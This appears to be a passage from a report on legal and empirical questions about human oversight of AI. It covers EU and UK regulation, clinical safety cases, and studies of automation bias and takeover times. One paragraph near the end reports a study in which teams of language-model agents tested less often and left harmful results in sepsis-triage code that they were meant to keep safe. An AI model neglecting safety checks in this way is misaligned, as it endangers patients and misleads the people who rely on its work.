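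*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than these roles suggest. The scan tool's network might be adapted from another firm's model and trained on images that a third firm labelled. The provider needs information from all of these firms, but a small one may have little power to insist on it.

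### Later dates and narrower scope

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing AI systems were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new dates, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or policing
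- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them, such as the scan tool.

The amendments also clarify what counts as a safety component. A camera system that stops lift doors from closing on people counts because it has a safety function. Software that just reduces waiting times counts only if its failure would endanger someone. Lawmakers also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, though Article 26 still requires competent overseers.

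The shuttle would probably fall outside all three articles. The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars, aircraft and several other products to the laws that already govern them. In 2026 lawmakers moved machinery into this group. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide, the Commission must now write the AI Act's design requirements, which include Article 14, into the machinery rules. The guide's list of provisions does not include Articles 25 and 26. A factory robot's maker would therefore have to design for oversight, but the factory's duty to assign competent overseers would have to come from other law, such as workplace safety law.

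### Britain's self-driving regime

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by contrast, counts a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot obtain authorisation by arguing that an alert supervisor will correct the software's mistakes in time.

This means the shuttle's safety can't depend on the supervisor when a man steps out just ahead. Under the Act, the driving software and the guard must make the vehicle acceptably safe against such hazards without her.

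The Act gives duties to three parties:

- The *authorised self-driving entity* has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. Every authorised vehicle must have one at all times, and a public register names it.
- A *licensed operator* has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a responsible person on board.
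- A *user-in-charge* sits in the vehicle, in a position to take control, while the vehicle drives itself.

Both companies must be of good repute and financially sound. The self-driving entity might be the carmaker or the software developer. Either way, one named company answers to the government for the whole vehicle, regardless of who trained the perception network or built the guard. This is simpler than the EU's chain of agreements, but the named company still has to get the information it needs from its suppliers.

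### What happens at a handover

Some vehicles will drive themselves only on certain roads and then hand over to the user-in-charge by issuing a *transition demand*, an instruction to take control by the end of a set period. The government must impose requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including one with disabilities, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. The vehicle must keep driving safely during that period, signal when it ends, and deal with the situation safely if the user does not respond.

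Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. She remains responsible for tolls and for matters such as being fit and qualified to drive. She also commits an offence if she sets off in a vehicle whose condition is obviously dangerous.

Suppose a car on a motorway gives its user ten seconds to take over (the Act sets no figure). If the car drifts across a line in the eighth second, she has committed no driving offence. If she has not taken control by the fifteenth second, her immunity has normally ended and she is responsible for what the car does. But if the car swerves into another lane because it cannot cope safely with an unresponsive user, she keeps her immunity for any offence that results.

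In court, she would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she blames how the car responded after that period ended, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, her defence may depend on the car's records.

The immunity covers only people inside the vehicle, so the shuttle's supervisor in her control room does not have it, but the duty to detect and respond to problems falls on the licensed operator that employs her. Running a driverless vehicle on a public road without a licensed operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

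### Which British rules already apply

The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to bring the full scheme into operation in 2027. The Act does not allow any authorisations until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles and it has taken effect. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall.

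These principles were still a draft in September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported them in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. Without an agreed measure, two assessors could look at the same crash record and disagree about whether a careful and competent driver would have done better.

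Some parts have started earlier. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, dates the rules on permits for automated passenger services from 15 May 2026. Restrictions on marketing follow on 7 January 2027, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. They are meant to stop companies from presenting driver assistance as self-driving. A person who uses driver assistance is still the driver and has no immunity, even if the car has been steering itself.

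A different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes it as already in force. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as a manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to work out whether the perception network, the guard or the supervisor failed.

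### Two safety cases for health software

English health services have for years required separate safety cases from the manufacturers of software and the organisations that use it. Two standards issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 cover software used in patient care. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each must keep a hazard log, write a safety case report, and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training.

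For the scan tool, both logs would include a missed bleed. The manufacturer might estimate how often the tool misses one and list the radiologist's reading as a further protection. The hospital has to show that this protection exists in its own wards. If a patient arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody reads the scan until morning, the manufacturer's safety case relies on a protection the hospital does not provide.

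Two reports make such a mismatch easier to find, but somebody has to compare them. Both reports may also contain the same error, for example if the hospital copies the manufacturer's estimate of how often radiologists overrule the tool.

The 2018 versions of both standards have stayed in use through several waves of medical AI, and NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that write clinical notes still required both. Further changes may follow from the recommendations that a national commission on AI in healthcare published on 10 September 2026. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that England's health safety investigators welcomed the commission's emphasis on shared responsibility and clear accountability, and its call for guidance to manufacturers on designing for the people who use their products. The commission only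 advises the government, so its recommendations do not yet change anyone's duties.

The table compares who answers for what under each regime.

| | EU AI Act | British vehicle law | English health standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component | Supplier agrees in writing to help the provider | Self-driving entity answers for the whole vehicle | Manufacturer answers for the whole product |
| Complete system | Provider | Self-driving entity | Manufacturer, under DCB0129 |
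| Daily operation | Deployer | Licensed operator, if nobody on board is in charge | Health organisation, under DCB0160 |
| Individual supervisor | No duty under Articles 14, 25 or 26 | User-in-charge has immunity until the transition period ends | Ordinary professional duties |
| Status | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Full scheme planned for 2027 | In use |

### Three gaps

A person or company may be unable to fulfil a duty that the law assigns them. In *Mind the gaps* (2020), Burton, Habli and colleagues, who are engineers, philosophers and lawyers, describe three ways autonomous systems can disrupt the usual arrangements for assigning responsibility.

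The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification describes. People want the shuttle to drive considerately around pedestrians, but its engineers can only train and test it against something more definite, such as a detection rate. The gap widens as the surroundings become less predictable, the system more complicated and people hand it more decisions. Lawmakers have the same difficulty, because "careful and competent" makes sense to a jury judging a human driver but an engineer cannot program it directly.

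The *responsibility gap* concerns moral blame. We normally hold people responsible for harm if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Suppose the shuttle hits a man because its network made a mistake that no test had revealed and the guard had too little room to stop the shuttle. The developers could not have predicted that particular mistake, and the supervisor had no time to act. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in the ordinary sense, although managers who knew the tests were thin might.

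The *liability gap* is that victims who have to prove negligence may go uncompensated because they cannot show which company was careless, especially if each reasonably relied on another's layer. Britain's insurance rule largely closes this gap for automated vehicles. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive narrows it by treating software as a product, so victims can claim for a defect without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

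Paying the victim does not close the responsibility gap. An insurer can compensate the pedestrian promptly even if nobody learns why the network failed or accepts that they should have prevented the failure.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also fill the responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and the companies behind it.

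One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed mistakes by the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. The light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

The British immunity for users-in-charge is meant to prevent this by removing blame for what the car does while the user is allowed to stop watching the road. The risk remains when she has to take over. A user woken by a transition demand may struggle to understand a complicated junction before the transition period ends, so much depends on how long regulators make that period. A driver using advanced driver assistance has no such immunity, though her attention may drift in much the same way.

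The EU rules protect overseers less directly, by requiring deployers to give them training, authority and support. A hospital that failed to do this would find it harder to blame a radiologist for missing a bleed. But if it had trained her and then sent her twice as many scans as she could read, the training record might make her look more at fault.

### Should the law require human oversight?

A person may recognise a failure that no designer foresaw, so Article 14 directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A legal duty also gives overseers some leverage with their employers. Without it, a hospital under financial pressure could drop the second look at each scan. People affected by a decision may also reasonably want someone who can hear their side and change it.

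The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) made the best-known objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises Green's review of 41 policies, which found that the policies often relied on people to do things that, on the available evidence, people cannot do reliably. An ineffective check may do more harm than none, because it offers false reassurance. An agency might adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, reasoning that an official will review every result.

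Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

Several writers have tried to defend human oversight by defining it more carefully. According to Crick, Crootof and colleagues (2023) point out that people in automated systems do several jobs, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, slowing a process down or being accountable for it. A radiologist who rarely catches the scan tool's mistakes may still be the right person to explain a diagnosis to a family. This is a fair argument against removing people altogether, but it does not support a safety case, which can claim credit only for errors that she catches. Laux (2024) looks beyond the individual reviewer to the institution, whose incentives and resources help determine whether a review is real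 or a formality.

Gaube and colleagues also count slower work as oversight, such as a compliance officer ordering retraining in response to patient reports. But this comes too late for the first patients affected.

Some financial regulators also doubt that having a person in the loop is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that overall accountability matters more.

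Green's objection is strongest when the human check is the reason for accepting a system that would otherwise be too dangerous. It is weaker when the system is already acceptably safe and a person adds protection against rare surprises. The British vehicle test roughly enforces this distinction by requiring the vehicle to be safe without anyone ready to intervene. That approach would not suit the scan tool, whose makers may never have intended it to work without a radiologist. Green's demand for evidence seems a better answer for the scan tool, and the word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators some basis for asking for that evidence.

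### Parliament's human rights committee

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick). The committee wanted reviewers of automated decisions to be informed and independent enough to form their own view.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee also concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. A hospital can train its radiologists, for instance, but cannot inspect the data the scan tool learned from.

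The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, and said responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations include duties on developers to investigate and address risks (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The government had two months to respond, and the recommendations have no legal force unless ministers and Parliament act on them.

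Even if the law shifted duties to developers, deployers would still need duties of their own, because only the hospital knows who is on duty overnight, just as only the developer can explain what the network learned. English health law already requires a safety case from each.

A court can use training records and contracts to decide whether the hospital trained its radiologist, whether she had the authority to overrule the tool, and who owes compensation for a missed bleed. But those documents don't show how many of the tool's mistakes she would catch at the end of a long shift, which someone has to measure by watching people do the work.

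## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Researchers have tested supervisors in driving simulators, on test tracks and with mock medical cases. The results depend on what they asked the supervisor to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight: *handover* (taking control), *error detection* and *synergy* (the supervisor and the system doing better together than either would alone). For synergy, the supervisor has to reject the system's errors without rejecting its correct outputs. A shuttle supervisor who stopped every vehicle at the slightest doubt would let few errors through, but the shuttles would stop too often to be useful.

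Most experiments test what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report before it reaches the patient's doctor. Gaube and colleagues divide slower oversight into systemic oversight, which improves the system over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. These two kinds are harder to test, partly because a session of an hour or two is too short for anyone to notice a drift in accuracy that takes months.

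### Taking over a moving vehicle

Takeover time usually runs from a car's takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that these averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

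Takeover times vary so widely partly because drivers use the time they have. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers also responded faster when the car alerted them with sound or vibration and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when holding a device or looking at another task. Age had no consistent effect.

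The effect of practice matters for a safety case because a driver's first real emergency may come after months without one. The slowest drivers matter too. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times usually have a long tail, so a warning that suits the average driver leaves some drivers with far too little time.

A quick response to a warning is not necessarily safe. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review, which found that drivers given three seconds' warning took 1.14 seconds on average to respond, while drivers given seven seconds took 3.04. The slower group still had almost four seconds left to brake or steer, compared with less than two for the faster group. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that very short warnings tend to produce abrupt, poorly controlled manoeuvres. Very long warnings bring little further benefit, and drivers may mistake them for false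 alarms.

Seven seconds is a common warning time for distracted drivers, but some of the studies in the review judged it too short. Researchers recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average allowed 2.65 seconds for the driver to respond and another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. At 25 km/h, the shuttle travels about 60 metres in those 8.65 seconds. Its supervisor would probably need longer than these drivers, who sat at the wheel and did not have to wait for video.

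Existing cars can give far less warning. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars alerted the driver only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. A driver who relied on the alert would have had about a fifth of the average takeover time.

Watching the road does not guarantee a response either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 drivers on a test track in a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, so a camera that checks where a driver is looking would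 have rated them as attentive. Victor and colleagues, who worked for Volvo Cars, concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act.

Recordings from real roads show that the danger often peaks after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver-assistance system switched off. They measured time to collision, or how long the vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

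A closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, so these figures don't show that the drivers made matters worse. But an experiment that measures only when the driver first touches the brake pedal will miss the most dangerous moment, which comes later.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Error detection can fail even when the supervisor has plenty of time. The clearest example is a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

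*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment with brain scans. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. In some of the cases, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table shows both studies' results by reader experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right | Mammograms rated correctly: AI wrong | Harmless brain scans rated clear: no AI | Harmless brain scans rated clear: false AI finding |
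|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Each brain-scan percentage comes from only 30 readings, so chance could explain why the experts showed no effect.

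Newer trials have used large language models, which give a diagnosis in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. Both groups had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

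This average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If all the harm came from the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors the AI made by itself. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the questions, because every physician answered alone first.

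According to the published counts, the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had initially chosen the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31, so their final answer was right for only 34% of the AI's errors. By comparison, the shuttle's risk budget required its supervisor to catch 99% of errors.

The same counts show the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described in software, where some demands are hard for everyone. Working alone, physicians were wrong on 27% of the questions that the AI got right and on 48% of those it got wrong. An estimate of human reliability based on all questions would therefore be too optimistic for the questions the AI gets wrong, where a second opinion matters.

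Physicians were more willing to follow the AI when they thought a source supported it, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right and they were wrong, physicians accepted the correction 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they did not. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI and in 23 of 25 if none did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the quality of the sources, so part of the difference may be because the more plausible errors were also easier to find support for.

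Not every study finds such heavy reliance. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, whether it was correct or not. Specialists who classify familiar images may trust their own judgment more than generalists who read an unfamiliar case. Relying too little on an AI system can also be a problem, because people then ignore its correct advice.

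When the AI is very accurate, automation bias causes little harm overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 32 readings (0.6%), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and 12 of those readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. If each of the 12 came from one of the 120 errors, a tenth of the AI's errors led to such harm. So the overall rate was low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, though these pathologists also seem to have been harder to mislead than the mammogram readers.

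### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including emergencies that nobody foresaw. Operators then get little practice in controlling the system by hand, yet have to take over when the task demands more skill than usual. Victor and colleagues describe the same irony in cars, where drivers pay less attention and become less able to resume control as the automation improves. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, for example, had to supervise a car that needed no help most of the time.

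According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military that complacent monitoring and uncritical acceptance of advice both result from how people divide their attention. Because attention is limited, a supervisor who has checked 500 correct outputs has good reason to attend to something else, as the model in *Queue & AI* also predicts.

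Rare errors are also harder to recognise. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint sign that the AI is wrong, and that such a sign is 20 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. How much the sign should worry her depends on how often the AI errs:

| How often the AI is wrong | Chance that it is wrong, given the sign |
|---|---|
| 30%, as in the later mammograms | 90% |
| 2.3%, as in the pathology trial | 32% |
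| 0.1% | 2% |

With the best AI, she would be right to dismiss the sign 98 times out of 100 and would let an error through the other two times. She needs stronger evidence, such as a second type of scan, because more effort does not solve this problem.

People miss rare targets in simple visual searches too. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that if an AI system sorts scans by risk, changing the share of cancers in each reading list, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an image. The software would then change how well the human layer performs, even if it never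 gave a radiologist a wrong answer.

Time pressure makes these problems worse. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as collecting evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. A supervisor with less time either acts on weaker evidence and causes more false alarms, or waits and misses more errors. Outputs that take longer to verify cause similar difficulty, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to check.

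### Whether people and AI do better together

Even a supervisor who catches some errors may make the overall result worse by overriding correct outputs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the better partner when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something. They tended to beat both partners when the person was the stronger one, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

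Medical trials with newer models mostly fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians who used it. One possible reason is that the physicians had little skill in prompting the model.

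In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. It produced its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own:

| Condition | Average score |
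|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their own opinion first, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored clearly higher with both ways of working than with ordinary resources. Neither way outscored the AI alone, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI sometimes misled people. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion, and rose in 36%.

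The clinicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all of the clinician's initial suggestions 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the AI did. A hospital that counted the two opinions as separate layers would therefore overestimate its protection.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had seen an AI's answers were less accurate than the AI alone. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 82.6% for the physicians. The physicians were right in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 where it was right, so accepting every AI answer would have produced 36 fewer errors.

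An improvement over unaided physicians is therefore weak evidence for human oversight as a safety layer. To claim assurance credit for its physicians, a hospital would have to show that they prevent more harm by catching the AI's errors than they cause by overruling its correct answers. The result does not mean that a hospital should remove its physicians, because the questions had fixed answers, whereas a real patient may mention something that nobody entered into the computer.

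### Tests of possible remedies

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt. All 44 physicians in the trial in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger loss. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested training directly in *Automation bias and errors*, an experiment on monitoring automated systems. People who had learned about automation bias followed the automation's wrong instructions less often, but they were no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. The shuttle's supervisor would have to notice such a problem if the perception network missed a pedestrian.

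One of the more encouraging results comes from showing people how uncertain a system's advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians trained to use AI to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without two cues. The first was the model's accuracy on a standard test, to set realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular case, averaged from three different language models' ratings and shown with a red, amber or green light. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

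This is about half the 14-point loss in the Pakistani trial, although the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the true benefit could be much smaller. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the result doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light also shares a weakness with guards that use learned perception. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green and the physician has even more reason to accept the mistake.

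Explanations of AI output have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI model reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of its reasoning did not remove the effect. The form of the explanation may matter, as *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports from a study in which 101 US radiologists made 2,020 assessments using language model output in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Readers can check step-by-step reasoning at each stage, but a list may make the wrong answer look like one of several plausible options.

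Another proposal is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit. Clinicians who answered first scored 3 points lower than those who saw the AI first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also scored 8.9% lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was probably not due to chance. But the AI in this trial was usually right, so being influenced by it mostly helped. The trial did not test whether answering first protects people from bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, every physician answered first, and they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it.

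An initial answer from staff also lets a hospital measure how often they and the AI fail on the same cases, which it cannot do if everyone sees the AI's answer first.

Managers can also insert deliberate errors into ordinary work to keep supervisors alert. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with simulations that include intentionally wrong AI advice. Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest this might help, since people miss targets less often when targets are more common. But the recommendation is not evidence that the method works on real AI errors. If the shuttle's operator tested its supervisor only with frozen video and obvious red-light violations, she might become very good at spotting those but no better at noticing a child beside the vehicle.

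### When several people share the checking

A second supervisor can catch errors that the first misses. If each missed 10% of errors independently, together they would miss 1%. But each may check less carefully because the other is there, an effect psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In the classic experiment, Darley and Latané (1968) had students listen over an intercom to someone who appeared to be having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening.

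Responding to a seizure is very different from reading a scan. Skitka and colleagues' experiment is closer, because it compared pairs with individuals monitoring automation. The pairs were just as likely to miss problems the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. The second person therefore added cost but no measurable protection. If two shuttle supervisors each relaxed enough to miss 30% of errors, together they would miss 9% even if their failures were independent, almost the same as one careful supervisor who misses 10%.

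Whenever rules require two people to check something, each may assume that the other has looked properly. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, and concluded that the two needed clearer roles. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match could have the same weakness.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents. Their subjects were Anthropic language models, not people, so the results cannot show how human checkers behave. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with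 a team of one manager and eight programmers, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

The teams usually wrote less safe programs than the single agent did. With the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. The teams tested the finished program less often, discovered harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix them. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of them.

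Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised the share by 32 points. The results suggest an experiment in which hospitals compare pairs of radiologists who are equally responsible for the AI's errors with pairs in which one radiologist has the final duty to check.

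### What changes outside the laboratory

Experimental sessions are short. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' study had used the automation for half an hour before the obstacle appeared, and the Pakistani physicians had 75 minutes for all six cases. Boredom over a night shift, or trust that builds over a year, could make people less careful than these studies found. But a supervisor who works with the same system for a year may also learn its typical mistakes.

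Researchers also choose how often the automation fails. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the cases for the physicians who received flawed advice. No hospital would keep a tool that erred this often. Realistic error rates are hard to study because the errors are so rare. If an AI system errs once in 1,000 scans, a radiologist who reads 50 scans in a session will see one error every 20 sessions on average. Supporting a claim that radiologists catch 99 in 100 errors would take about 460 errors, and therefore about 460,000 scans.

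A higher error rate could bias the results in either direction. It gives participants more chances to become suspicious, which should make them more careful. But the mammogram readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and believed the system was a real product, so they may have trusted it far more than its performance justified.

Finally, nobody gets hurt if a participant misdiagnoses a written case or crashes a simulated car. That may make participants careless, but they may also be more careful than usual because they know researchers are grading them and they have no queue of real patients waiting. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. One set of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds in the mainly simulator-based studies. Researchers cannot ethically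 give doctors deliberately wrong advice about real patients, so trials in working clinics, such as the Swedish mammography trial, have to wait for the AI to make mistakes.

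## Trials and operating records of deployed systems

The Swedish mammography trial used an AI system to determine how many radiologists would read each woman's images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every examination. They then counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

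### One reader or two

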